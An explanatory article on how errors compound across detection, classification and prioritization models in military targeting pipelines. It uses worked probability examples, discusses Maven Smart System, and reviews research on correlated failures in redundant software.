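# How errors spread through chained detection, classification and prioritization models in military targeting

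## What a targeting pipeline does and how its errors are counted

A targeting pipeline is a sequence of models, databases and human checks that turns sensor data into a list of objects proposed for attack. Each stage works on the output of the one before it. A detector marks where in an image something of interest may be. A classifier assigns the object to a category, such as launcher or civilian truck, and a lookup compares it with stored records. A prioritizer then ranks the candidates by value, urgency or suitability for attack. The pipeline puts forward candidates, called nominations, for a person to accept or reject.

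AI has been used in automatic target recognition, the military term for finding and labelling targets in sensor images, since the 1980s, according to *Analyzing Errors in Controlled Turret System Given Target Location Input* (Karlson, Ban and colleagues, 2024). Militaries divide the work more finely than the five steps above. *Mapping Artificial Intelligence to the Naval Tactical Kill Chain* (Johnson, Green and colleagues) lists 28 functions between first detecting a target and evaluating the attack, with separate functions for detecting, classifying, identifying, validating, nominating and prioritizing. The paper explains that the process is called a chain because an interruption at any stage can break it. An interruption is easy to notice, but the paper adds that a function can also introduce or increase uncertainty, and the process may then finish without interruption and with the wrong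 object as its target.

End-to-end reliability is the measure that matters for the whole pipeline. It is the probability that the final output is right, given what was really there at the start. No military is known to have published a test of it for a complete targeting pipeline. The public record consists of tests of single stages and descriptions of how they fit together.

### From image to nomination

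Suppose a satellite photographs a flatbed truck loaded with drainage pipes, parked beside a warehouse. The truck is invented, and so are its scores.

The sensor passes on pixels from one moment. Where the truck came from and who unloads it an hour later are already missing.

Karlson and colleagues describe the output of current detectors as a box around each object, a class label and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Someone has to set a threshold, and the software discards any box that scores below it. If the threshold is 0.5 and the truck scores 0.62, the software passes on the truck's box but not the rest of the image, which includes the builders' yard across the road with its stacks of identical pipes. One of the discarded boxes may hold a real launcher under a net, and no later stage will examine it.

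A box can also be slightly misplaced. Karlson and colleagues simulated a gun turret that aimed at the centre of each box, with stationary targets at 500 to 3,000 metres, and concluded that the AI was a significant source of error. They simulated only the step from detector to gun.

The classifier, which in many current networks is part of the same model as the detector, then scores the truck 0.55 for launcher, 0.40 for civilian truck and 0.05 for everything else. It passes on only the label "launcher". This leaves out the 0.40 for civilian truck, which is probably the number an analyst would most want. The label also hides a less obvious doubt, because a model with no category for pipe carriers can only divide its score among the categories it has. A designer can forward the full list of scores and keep the image one click away, but the next stage is usually built to take one label, and people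 working through hundreds of entries want one word.

The lookup then compares the truck's coordinates with a database of known sites. The warehouse belonged to a missile depot eight years ago, and nobody has updated the entry since. The lookup returns "at known depot" without the date of the record. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) describes a similar fault in air planning, where staff keep target lists in spreadsheets and slides. If a site moves from the target list to the no-strike list and someone works from an outdated copy of either, civilians can be harmed. According to Military Times, preliminary findings on the February 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, pointed to outdated intelligence of this sort.

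A launcher at a known depot is a valuable target, so the prioritizer ranks the truck fourth out of 116. The rank leaves out most of the information behind it, including the classifier's score. A launcher that the classifier scored at 0.55 can rank directly above one it scored at 0.98.

The human reviewer could recover most of the missing information by opening the full image, asking for the other scores and checking the age of the depot record, but each step takes time. In *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Katrina Manson's book on the Pentagon's Project Maven, Kraus (2026) repeats one officer's account of rapidly agreeing with the algorithm: "Accept. Accept. Accept." Even less information may be passed on after acceptance. Kraus writes that the target packages the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps sent to Ukraine in 2022 often included an elevation, a time stamp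 and a slightly imprecise location. He mentions no image or confidence score, but a book review may leave out such details.

### Counting the errors

In another example with invented counts, a detector has boxed 1,000 vehicles, 20 of which are launchers, and a classifier labels them all. A confusion matrix is a table that shows how often objects of each true class receive each label.

| What the vehicle was | Label: launcher | Label: other vehicle | Total |
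|---|---|---|---|
| Launcher | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Other vehicle | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 116 | 884 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of real targets that a stage finds, here 18 of 20, or 90 percent. The false alarm rate is the share of non-targets that it wrongly marks as targets, here 98 of 980, or 10 percent. Precision is the share of its positive outputs that are correct, here 18 of 116, or about 16 percent. The base rate is the share of real targets among all the objects examined, here 2 percent.

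Accuracy in the everyday sense, the share of all labels that are right, is 900 out of 1,000. So a vendor could truthfully call this model 90 percent accurate while about five of every six vehicles that it marks as launchers are something else. The cause is the base rate. With recall *r*, false alarm rate *f* and base rate *b*,

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

The same model's precision rises to 90 percent over a military parking area with 500 launchers and 500 other vehicles.

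Accuracy can rise as a model becomes less useful. If a higher threshold leads the classifier to mark only 14 of the 20 launchers and 20 of the 980 other vehicles, recall falls to 70 percent, precision rises to 41 percent and accuracy rises to 97.4 percent. The loss of recall may or may not be worth the gain in precision, but a model that never marks anything as a launcher reaches 98 percent accuracy. For this reason, testers of target recognition have traditionally plotted the probability of detection against the false alarm rate over a range of thresholds, which produces a receiver operating characteristic curve.

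The scoring rule affects the percentage as much as the set of objects does. Karlson and colleagues count a detector's box as correct only if it overlaps the true box by more than a chosen amount, so a stricter overlap rule can lower recall even when the model's output stays the same. A classifier's accuracy depends on the categories in the test. If two types of launcher and bread vans each have their own category, confusing the two launchers lowers accuracy as much as confusing a launcher with a bread van. If the launchers share a category, the first mistake is not counted. False alarm rates are harder to calculate for detectors because empty ground does not divide into countable non-targets. Precision and recall do not require that count, which helps explain why they are popular in object detection.

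The classifier's recall counts only the objects that the detector passed on to it. Suppose the detector missed five other launchers, so that the scene held 25. The classifier's recall is still 18 of 20, but the recall of the two stages together is 18 of 25, or 72 percent.

A model is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If it gives each of many vehicles a 0.9 chance of being a launcher, about nine in ten of them are launchers. In 2021, an experimental US Air Force model was right about 25 percent of the time while reporting 90 percent confidence, an Air Force general told Defense One in remarks repeated by Military Times. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn more generally that classifiers can report wrong answers with high confidence. Calibration also depends on the base rate. If engineers tune a model's scores on a test set that is half launchers, a positive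 label with 90 percent confidence may be right 90 percent of the time on that set, but the same label is right only 16 percent of the time among the 1,000 vehicles in the table. A prioritizer that uses the uncorrected score then ranks vehicles by an inflated chance of being launchers.

### Lost targets and wrong nominations

A pipeline as a whole can fail by losing a real target or by nominating something that is not one. Combining the two into a single error rate hides how often each occurs, which a commander needs to know.

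A launcher that the pipeline loses may still fire and kill people, but the next satellite pass offers another chance to find it. If a wrong nomination survives review and someone attacks the pipe truck, the attack can't be undone. Johnson and colleagues distinguish proactive strike missions from reactive defensive ones. For a ship with a missile closing on it, losing the target is the more urgent danger, so no single threshold suits both settings.

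An added stage that can only reject nominations may remove wrong ones, but it cannot recover lost targets. If a reviewer checks the 116 vehicles marked as launchers and rejects 60 of the 98 wrong ones and, by mistake, 2 of the 18 real ones, wrong nominations drop from 98 to 38 and correct ones from 18 to 16. The reviewer never sees the two launchers that the classifier labelled as other vehicles or the five that the detector missed. How many wrong nominations such a stage removes depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the model before it.

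To recover missed targets, a designer has to lower the detector's threshold, or run a second detector on the same image and pass on anything that either one marks. Both changes also let in more non-targets. "We added another check" is therefore an incomplete safety claim, because the effect on errors depends on whether the check can add objects or only remove them.

Prioritizers make errors harder to count because they rank candidates without deleting any. If the staff can examine only 40 candidates a day, a launcher ranked 41st is lost for at least that day, just as if the detector had missed it. A pipe truck ranked fourth takes up one of the 40 places, so a wrong nomination can cause a lost target.

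### What Maven Smart System does and where people decide

The best-documented system of this kind is Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir built and the US military uses to combine intelligence and coordinate targeting. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to help analysts search drone footage. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Defense One, 2026) reports that all US combatant commands now use it. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes an official who said the number of users grew from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 in September.

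*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, distinguishes "Maven", a Pentagon program that includes automatic target recognition models, from Maven Smart System, the platform that displays their output along with many other feeds. CSIS cites 179 data sources for the US command in the Middle East in 2024. An accuracy figure for "Maven" may therefore describe only a vision model, not the nominations that leave the platform.

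Public accounts describe the early stages most clearly. Computer-vision models find and label potential targets in satellite or drone imagery, which appear in yellow boxes on the user's screen. Analysts are responsible for reviewing and validating the labels. *AI at war* (Pigman, 2026) quotes a CSIS director who calls the system "essentially an overlay" that fuses sensor data, satellite imagery and information on enemy troops.

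Accounts of the ranking stage differ. CSIS describes an algorithm that proposes and ranks strike assets (aircraft or other means of attack) for a target the user has already selected. The user can compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel. A prioritizer in the sense used above ranks targets instead. Military Times reports that Maven also ranks targets, using Anthropic's language model Claude to order them semi-autonomously by strategic importance. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco credit the system with helping the 18th Airborne Corps develop and prioritize targets for ground fires, but don't specify how much of the ordering the software did. Target ranking is the least certain part of the public description, and it may change soon, since CSIS reports that the Pentagon has required its vendors to remove Claude.

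In these accounts, people validate a label, select a target, choose an asset and order the strike. Once a human approves, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write, the system automatically sends target information and fire orders to artillery units. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in a talk quoted by CSIS that before the platform existed, staff moved detections by hand between eight or nine systems. Joining the systems removes the errors introduced by retyping coordinates, but it also removes occasions on which a person might have noticed a mistake. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco also see a risk that users will check less because they assume the software has already cross-checked everything.

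CSIS maintains that the platform can speed up decisions without loss of rigor or judgment, but its performance figures cover pace and staffing. It reports that about 20 people in an exercise matched a 2003 targeting cell of more than 2,000. Stanley, in Harper's report, credits Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the 2026 war with Iran, or roughly 340 a day. If 1 percent of those targets were wrong nominations that got through review, 130 strikes would have hit the wrong object. Harper's report gives no error rate.

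Putting a person in the loop also does not settle what that person has to check. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point argues that Army doctrine itself must specify the decision points at which a human has to intervene. For the pipe truck, such a rule would have to require someone to look at the builders' yard and the date on the depot record, not just click on "launcher".

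## The arithmetic of a chain of imperfect models

A launcher reaches a human reviewer only if the detector finds it, the classifier labels it correctly and the prioritizer ranks it high enough for someone to get to it. Even if each stage works most of the time, the sequence can fail often. The failure rate can be calculated with elementary probability, and it differs for lost targets and wrong nominations. The rates in the examples are round numbers chosen for easy arithmetic and do not describe any fielded model.

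### When every stage has to succeed

Suppose a detector finds 900 of 1,000 launchers. The classifier labels 810 of those 900 correctly, and the prioritizer ranks 729 of the 810 high enough for review. Each stage succeeded with 90 percent of what it received, and 72.9 percent of the launchers got through. In symbols, if A₁, A₂ and A₃ are the events that the three stages handle a given launcher correctly, then

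P(A₁ and A₂ and A₃) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × P(A₃ | A₁ and A₂),

where the vertical bar means "given that". This equation needs no assumptions, because each factor is just the share of the previous stage's survivors that also survive the next one.

The trouble is that a vendor who tests a classifier on its own usually measures P(A₂), its success rate on all the launchers in a test set. The chain depends on P(A₂ | A₁), its success rate on the launchers that this particular detector finds. The two are equal if the stages fail independently, meaning that the detector's success with a launcher makes the classifier's success neither more nor less likely. Only then can an engineer multiply the separate test results:

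end-to-end success = *r*₁ × *r*₂ × … × *r*ₙ.

By the product rule, a chain of five stages that each succeed 95 percent of the time succeeds 77.4 percent of the time. For the whole chain to reach 95 percent, five equal stages would each have to succeed about 99 percent of the time, which is the fifth root of 0.95. If all 28 functions that Johnson and colleagues list for a naval engagement had to succeed, and each did so 99 percent of the time, the whole sequence would succeed about 75 percent of the time.

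The rule came out of missile engineering. According to Høyland and Rausand (1994), in *A brief history of reliability*, the first ten German V-1 missiles all failed even though their builders had tried to use high-quality parts. The builders consulted a mathematician, Robert Lusser, who worked out that if a system needs all its parts to work, its reliability is the product of the parts' reliabilities. *Reliability Engineering Handbook, Volume 1* instead describes Lusser as a member of the V-1 test programme, so the story may be embellished. Høyland and Rausand add that the rule holds only under special assumptions. The most important one here is that the parts fail independently.

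By 1952 American missile engineers were using the same arithmetic. Carhart (1952), in *Reliability in Guided Missile Systems*, calculated that a missile with 50 parts in series, each 99 percent reliable, works 60 percent of the time, and that one with 300 such parts works 5 percent of the time. He also calculated that if a missile is to fail only 5 percent of the time, each part can fail about 1 percent of the time if it has five major components, or about 0.1 percent if it has 50 smaller ones.

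Finding the faulty part from an overall success rate is much harder. A success rate of 73 percent could come from three stages at 90 percent each, or from two perfect stages and one at 73 percent. Carhart reported that 36 of the 68 captured V-2 rockets that the United States fired after the war failed, and that engineers established the cause of only six of those failures.

When parts in series tend to fail together, multiplying their reliabilities gives too low a figure for the whole chain. PTC's *Product Rule*, a software vendor's guide, gives the example of two equally strong parts that suffer the same shock in transport. If they always break or survive together, the pair is as reliable as one part alone. The examples that follow assume independent failures as a starting point, but how often detectors and classifiers fail together has to be measured.

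Multiplying success rates on launchers also covers only lost targets. Wrong nominations need a calculation of their own.

### Ten thousand objects

Suppose a detector examines 10,000 objects, of which 100 are launchers. Its recall is 0.95 and its false alarm rate is 0.05, so it passes on 95 launchers and 495 of the 9,900 other objects. About one in six of these 590 detections is a launcher. A classifier with recall 0.95 and false alarm rate 0.10 then examines the detections and keeps about 90 of the launchers and about 50 of the other objects. The pipeline has nominated about 140 objects, and about 65 percent of them are launchers.

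The product rule explains the lost launchers. The two stages together have a recall of 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90 percent, which is lower than the recall of either model. But the false alarm rates multiply too, because a bread van ends up on the list only if both models are wrong about it. The combined rate is 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.005, so one non-launcher in 200 gets through, compared with one in 20 for the detector alone.

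An added model can raise a chain's precision even as it lowers recall. In this example, the classifier discarded five real launchers and removed 445 wrong boxes, so recall fell from 95 to 90 percent while precision rose from 16 to 65 percent. Simple accounts of chained models often miss this because they multiply a few accuracy figures and conclude that every added model makes the system worse.

Odds show how much each stage contributes. Before any model runs, the odds that an object is a launcher are 1 to 99. When a stage marks an object as a launcher, its odds are multiplied by the stage's recall divided by its false alarm rate:

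odds after = odds before × (*r*₁/*f*₁) × (*r*₂/*f*₂).

The detector's ratio is 0.95/0.05, or 19, and the classifier's is 0.95/0.10, or 9.5. Together they raise the odds 180.5 times, to 180.5 to 99, which again gives about 65 percent. (With many categories instead of two, engineers do the same bookkeeping by multiplying confusion matrices.)

A further filter therefore raises precision whenever its recall is higher than its false alarm rate, which is a very easy condition to meet. It also lowers recall unless it never rejects a real target. A designer can reach almost any precision by adding filters, as long as the filters are independent and the commander accepts missing more launchers.

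Adding a second detector raises recall if the pipeline keeps anything either one marks. Carhart recommended spare components for missiles and gave the example of two guidance systems, each with a reliability of 75 percent. If either can do the job, the pair has a reliability of 94 percent, because it fails only when both do. Two independent detectors of the kind described above have a joint recall of 99.75 percent. Unlike a spare guidance system, the second detector also adds false alarms, nearly doubling their rate to 9.75 percent.

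The table compares four arrangements, with the same 10,000 objects and the same error rates for each type of model.

| Arrangement | Launchers nominated | Others nominated | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 95 | 495 | 95% | 16% |
| Detector, then classifier | 90 | 50 | 90% | 65% |
| Detector, then two classifiers in turn | 86 | 5 | 86% | 95% |
| Either of two detectors, then classifier | 95 | 97 | 95% | 50% |

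The third row is probably the least realistic, because a second classifier that works from the same pixels as the first is unlikely to reject nine-tenths of the first one's mistakes.

Designers can also make a single stage stricter instead of adding another. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) models a system that flags people who match at least a certain number of suspicious attributes. Raising that number cuts false flags very quickly. Past a certain point, the system also starts to miss real targets, and precision levels off or improves more slowly than it would if recall stayed fixed. Raising the threshold of a target recognition model probably has a similar effect, since launchers under nets or in shadow get lower scores than launchers in the open.

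### When targets are rare

With the models unchanged, precision depends on how many launchers there are to find.

| Launchers among 10,000 objects | Launchers nominated | Others nominated | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 900 | 45 | 95% |
| 100 | 90 | 50 | 65% |
| 10 | 9 | 50 | 15% |
| 1 | about 1 | 50 | 2% |

The number of wrong nominations hardly changes, because nearly all the objects are non-launchers in every row but the first, while the number of correct ones falls. With fewer than about 55 launchers in 10,000 objects, most nominations are wrong. To reach 90 percent precision with 10 launchers and the same recall, the combined false alarm rate would have to drop from one in 200 to about one in 10,000.

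A successful campaign can lower precision. If strikes destroy half of the 100 launchers and nothing else changes, precision drops from 65 to about 48 percent. The software's recall and false alarm rate, as measured in the first week, would still be correct, but the precision measured then would now be too high.

Other fields that search for rare things have the same problem. *Provocative radio transients and base rate bias* (2012) uses a hypothetical example of a million radio signals, 10 of them from extraterrestrials, and an algorithm that is wrong 0.1 percent of the time. The algorithm would flag about 10 signals from extraterrestrials and 1,000 natural ones, so about 1 percent of its detections would be correct. *Addressing the Pitfalls of Image-Based Structural Health Monitoring* (2024) gives a similar warning about software that looks for rare damage in pictures of structures, which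 is closer to what a detector does with satellite images.

Computer security has the longest practical record of the base-rate problem. In *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, Erbacher (2022) of the US Army Research Laboratory repeats a warning from 2000 that useful intrusion detection needs a very low false alarm rate as well as high recall. He reports that most machine-learning detectors still had false alarm rates of around one in a hundred, with a rare exception at one in a thousand. These rates show that the problem remained unsolved two decades after the warning, but they can't be applied to target recognition, because detecting a network attack is a different problem from finding a launcher in a satellite image.

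Developers who know the formula can still underestimate its effect. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a model for finding malicious commands among ordinary ones on company computers. The model produced far more false alarms than its developers expected, and they later traced the excess to the base rate. They still advised against lowering the false alarm rate much further, because the model would then miss real attacks, and argued that it was better to have analysts sift through the extra alerts.

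That advice fits a security office, where an analyst who dismisses a false alert loses some time. In targeting, the reviewer's mistakes can kill people. With 10 launchers among 10,000 objects, the reviewer gets 59 nominations, 50 of which are wrong. A reviewer who catches 90 percent of the wrong ones still approves five, along with at most nine real launchers.

*Base rate neglect in computer science education* (2022) describes counting cases instead of combining percentages as a known remedy for base-rate neglect. A commander could ask how many of every 100 objects on the list are launchers. The answer has to come with the base rate it assumes, or it will mislead in the next area the pipeline searches.

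### What ranking adds

If the staff can review only 40 of the 140 nominations, they will see at most 40 of the 100 launchers. A perfect ranking would fill all 40 places with launchers, and a random ranking would include about 26.

Ranking by score also introduces a bias. An object can rank first because it is valuable or because its score is too high, so overestimates are more common at the top of the list. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect to get less than the estimate, even if each estimate, taken alone, is as likely to be too low as too high.

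If two launchers are each worth 50 points to a commander, and the prioritizer independently scores each one 40 or 60 with equal probability, its scores are right on average. There are four equally likely results: 60 and 60, 60 and 40, 40 and 60, and 40 and 40. The higher score is 60 in three of them and 40 in one, so the launcher at the top of the list scores 55 on average, although it is worth 50.

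Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a short proof for any number of options. Call the option with the highest score *s* and the option with the highest true value *t*. Then

score(*s*) − value(*s*) ≥ score(*s*) − value(*t*) ≥ score(*t*) − value(*t*).

The first inequality holds because no option is worth more than *t*, and the second because no option scores higher than *s*. If the scores are unbiased, the last difference averages zero, so the first difference, the overestimate of the chosen option, averages zero or more.

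The bias grows with the length of the list. Assuming candidates of equal value and normally distributed errors, Smith and Winkler calculated that the top score is too high by an average of 0.85 standard deviations with three candidates and 1.54 with ten. The same calculation for 100 candidates gives about 2.5. If a prioritizer's scores are typically off by 10 points, the top entry on a list of 100 such candidates looks about 25 points better than it is.

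Real candidates differ in value, which reduces the effect. When the true values of three candidates lie one standard deviation apart, the average overestimate is 0.54, and the best candidate ranks first 73 percent of the time. The original paper gave 0.22 for that case because of a simulation error. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected it in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* and concluded that the bias fades more slowly than they had first reported. An error shared by all the scores also matters less for this purpose, because it moves every candidate up or down together.

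A prioritizer that works from labels can do worse than the theorem suggests, because a wrong label can change an object's score enormously. If the prioritizer puts everything labelled "launcher" first, all of the classifier's false alarms go to the top of the list. With the 1,000 vehicles in the earlier confusion matrix, 98 of the first 116 entries would not be launchers.

For the same reason, a prioritizer's own scores are a poor measure of how well it works. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) examined 55 papers on data-driven decision-making from *Management Science*. All but two estimated the benefits of a decision rule with a model-based method, whose estimates this selection effect inflates. A headquarters would make a similar mistake if it added up its prioritizer's scores to report the value of the targets it had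 chosen. It would need an assessment of those targets from another source.

Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian correction, which moves each score towards the value that an analyst would have expected beforehand. The noisier the score, the further it moves. Suppose the true values of candidates average 50 points with a standard deviation of 10, and the errors in a score have a standard deviation of *e*. If both follow normal distributions, the corrected score is

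50 + (score − 50) × 100/(100 + *e*²).

A vehicle in a hazy image scores 80 with *e* = 20, and a vehicle in a sharp image scores 75 with *e* = 5. Correction lowers the first score to 56 and the second to 70, so the vehicle in the sharp image now ranks higher.

Ben-Haim objects that someone has to supply the probability distributions, and that their source is often unclear. There may also be no single right correction. *Valuing Winners* (2026), on choosing among options after randomized experiments, finds that the best method depends on the decision-maker's objective. The nearest source for *e* in a targeting pipeline is the earlier stages, whose confidence scores indicate which detections are doubtful. The prioritizer cannot make the correction if it receives only a label.

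### What a label leaves out

The classifier labeled the pipe truck from the earlier example a "launcher" but did not pass on its score of 0.55. This loss becomes measurable when a later stage weighs new evidence. Suppose a radar pass gives a reading four times as likely from a truck as from a launcher. If the classifier's scores are well calibrated, the odds that the vehicle is a launcher fall from 55:45 to about 14:45, a probability of 23 percent. For a second vehicle that the classifier scored 0.98, the same reading lowers the probability only to 92 percent. With both scores, a sensible rule would reject the first vehicle and keep the second.

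Software that receives only the word "launcher" cannot tell the two vehicles apart. Its best starting estimate is the average precision of such labels, 65 percent in the example with 10,000 objects. The radar reading lowers that to 31 percent for both vehicles. Rejecting both loses a nearly certain launcher, while keeping both leaves the pipe truck on the list. No setting of the later threshold can fix this, because the label omits the information that distinguishes the vehicles.

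Thresholds in the detector cause the same loss earlier in the chain. If the cut-off is 0.5, the software discards a box with a calibrated score of 0.45. A later radar reading four times as likely from a launcher as from a truck would have raised the probability that the box contains a launcher to 77 percent. A designer could keep such boxes until all the evidence is in, but the later stages would then have to process many more boxes.

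Passing on scores helps only if they match how often the model is right. The experimental Air Force model mentioned earlier reported 90 percent confidence but was right about 25 percent of the time. If a later stage combined that 90 percent with the truck-like radar reading, it would put the chance of a launcher at 69 percent, whereas using the true 25 percent would give 8 percent.

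## When models fail on the same inputs

In the example with 10,000 objects, a bread van reached the list only if the detector and the classifier were both wrong about it, and the example assumed that their mistakes were unrelated. In practice, the two models usually process the same pixels, which can produce correlated errors. These are errors that two stages make on the same inputs more often than would happen by chance. Haze that blurs a launcher's outline for the detector also blurs it for the classifier, and a load of drainage pipes looks like a row of missile tubes to both.

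Sometimes several stages fail together because of a single fault, called a common cause. If the database lookup and the human reviewer both rely on the same old depot record, the reviewer's check adds nothing on that point. Shared training data are harder to notice. Two vendors can build different networks but train them on the same labelled satellite images, and if those images include no pipe trucks, both models will probably get pipe trucks wrong.

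Camouflage and decoys add a further problem because an opponent can choose the inputs. Cloud covers easy and difficult targets alike, but a crew that discovers which camouflage net works will put it over every launcher.

### Inputs that are hard for every model

The standard mathematical account of shared failures comes from software engineering. Engineers had hoped to make critical software safer through N-version programming, in which separate teams write their own versions of the same program and the versions vote. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed why versions written by teams with no contact can still fail on the same inputs.

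Their model gives every input *x* a difficulty θ(*x*), the share of all the programs that programmers might write for the task that would fail on that input. If two versions are picked at random from this population, the chance that both fail on *x* is θ(*x*)². Averaged over the inputs that occur in use, this becomes

P(both fail) = *p*² + σ²,

where *p* is the average failure rate and σ² is the variance of the difficulty across inputs. The first term is the product rule. The second is zero only if practically every input is equally difficult, so any variation in difficulty makes joint failures more common than the product rule predicts.

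The same reasoning applies to two detectors, if one thinks of them as drawn from all the detectors that vendors could have trained. Suppose 90 percent of inputs are easy, with a failure rate of 0.01, and 10 percent are hard, with a failure rate of 0.5. Each model fails on 5.9 percent of inputs. Under independence both would fail on 0.35 percent, but the actual figure is 2.5 percent, about seven times as high:

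0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.5² ≈ 0.025.

When the first model fails, there is an 85 percent chance that the input was hard. The second model therefore fails on about 43 percent of the inputs that the first model failed on, compared with 5.9 percent of all inputs.

The variance term also raises the probability that both models succeed:

P(both succeed) = (1 − *p*)² + σ².

In the example, a launcher's chance of passing both models rises from 88.5 to 90.7 percent, so the product rule understates it. Correlation is harmful where one stage is supposed to catch or make up for another's mistakes.

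In the earlier example of 10,000 objects, the detector wrongly marked 495, and the classifier then accepted a tenth of them. If the classifier tends to fail on the same objects as the detector and accepts half of them instead, about 248 wrong objects reach the list along with the 90 launchers, and precision falls from 65 to 27 percent. Testing the classifier separately could miss this. If it wrongly accepts only 7.9 percent of the other 9,405 non-launchers, its false alarm rate over all 9,900 is still the stated 10 percent.

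Recall may improve slightly at the same time. Suppose two of the five launchers the classifier gets wrong are among the five the detector already missed. The classifier then rejects only three of the 95 that reach it, and the pipeline nominates 92 launchers instead of 90. A commander who looked only at recall would think the models worked together better than expected.

Voting also helps less when models fail on the same inputs. If failures were independent, a majority vote of three models would cut the failure rate in the easy-and-hard example from 5.9 to 1.0 percent. It cuts the rate only to 5.0 percent, because the majority is wrong half the time on the hard inputs. Eckhardt and Lee also asked whether adding versions beyond some best number could make things worse, and it can. If each model fails on 60 percent of the hard inputs, the failure rate across all inputs is 6.9 percent for a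 single model, 6.5 percent for three voting models, 6.8 percent for five and 7.1 percent for seven.

All these figures depend on the share of inputs that are hard. If an opponent's nets raise that share from 10 to 50 percent, each model in the first example fails on 25.5 percent of inputs and both fail on 12.5 percent. A joint failure rate measured over a training range may therefore be of little use for predicting the rate over a battlefield, even if neither model has changed.

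### Models with different weaknesses

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that both versions come from the same population, so the same inputs are hard for both. Littlewood and Miller (1989) dropped that assumption and considered versions that their developers deliberately build by different methods. Each method then has a difficulty function of its own, and

P(both fail) = *p*₁*p*₂ + cov(θ₁, θ₂).

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods. Unlike a variance, it can also be negative, in which case the two methods fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Littlewood points out in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* that this is a theoretical possibility, and a design has to achieve it.

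Suppose an optical model fails half the time on the 10 percent of targets under cloud, and a radar model fails half the time on a different 10 percent, parked among metal sheds. Each fails 1 percent of the time on its other targets. Each model then has an overall failure rate of 5.9 percent, but they fail together on only about 0.11 percent of targets, less than a third of the 0.35 percent that independence would give. A second optical model with the same overall failure rate could fail together with the first on 2.5 percent of targets. An engineer choosing a second model therefore needs to know which inputs it fails on, which its overall accuracy doesn't show.

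The advantage of using two sensors can disappear when the same targets are hard for both. A net that scatters radar and blocks the camera's view can cause this, and so can a decoy with the right shape and the right amount of metal. Maintenance can also make failures overlap. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a trade-off in which debugging makes each version of a program more reliable but may leave the versions less diverse. Similarly, if two vendors retrain their models on the same file of past mistakes, each model may improve but become a poorer check on the other.

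Littlewood and Miller found an optimal way to divide different methods among versions for certain systems that need only one version to work. For a two-out-of-three vote, they found no similarly simple rule free of conditions that nobody can verify in practice.

### Twenty-seven programs for one missile problem

The best-known experiment on whether programs fail independently involved a launch decision. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program from the same specification. The program read simulated radar echoes and decided whether they came from a threat that called for an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that a shared set would not filter out shared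 faults.

Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared 241 results per case with those of a thoroughly tested reference program. Six programs never failed, and the worst got 99 percent of the cases right. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases, and eight failed together on two of those. According to a calculation in the Shape of Code blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), independent failures at the same rates would have produced about 127 cases in which at least two programs failed.

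The shared faults were mostly subtle. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which is false at limited numerical precision. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Two programs with that fault failed 231 and 37 times, and the 231 cases included all 37. The common faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed all involved programs from both universities, so teaching at one university does not explain them.

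Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected to the result. They said that the programs were small and poorly tested, and that the students who wrote them had not followed a proper N-version process. They also argued that a later UCLA experiment had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance. Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, a partisan account. They wrote that counting identical faults does not show whether programs fail independently, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, and that they could find no test of independence in the published UCLA results. A NASA study of 20 programs, whose team included one of the critics, tested for independence and also rejected it.

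Knight and Leveson have the stronger argument in this exchange on the narrow question of whether separate development guarantees independent failures. They claimed only that it does not, and only for this one problem. Their figures also show that voting among three programs removed most failures, even though the failures were correlated. The average failure rate in the reply is 0.0007 for a single program and 0.00004 for three programs that vote.

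Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), a Swedish and Canadian team, repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, using AI coding agents in place of students. They obtained 48 acceptable programs from five agent systems in three programming languages. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the failing programs used the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains all three. Using different agent systems gave limited protection. Among pairs of programs from different systems in which both failed at least once, 87 of 158 failed on exactly the same inputs.

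Voting again reduced failures, from an average of 387 per program to 131 per group of three. Much of that gain came from outvoting one program that accounted for more than half of all the failures. The worst groups of three still failed 419 times, because two members with the same fault outvote a correct third.

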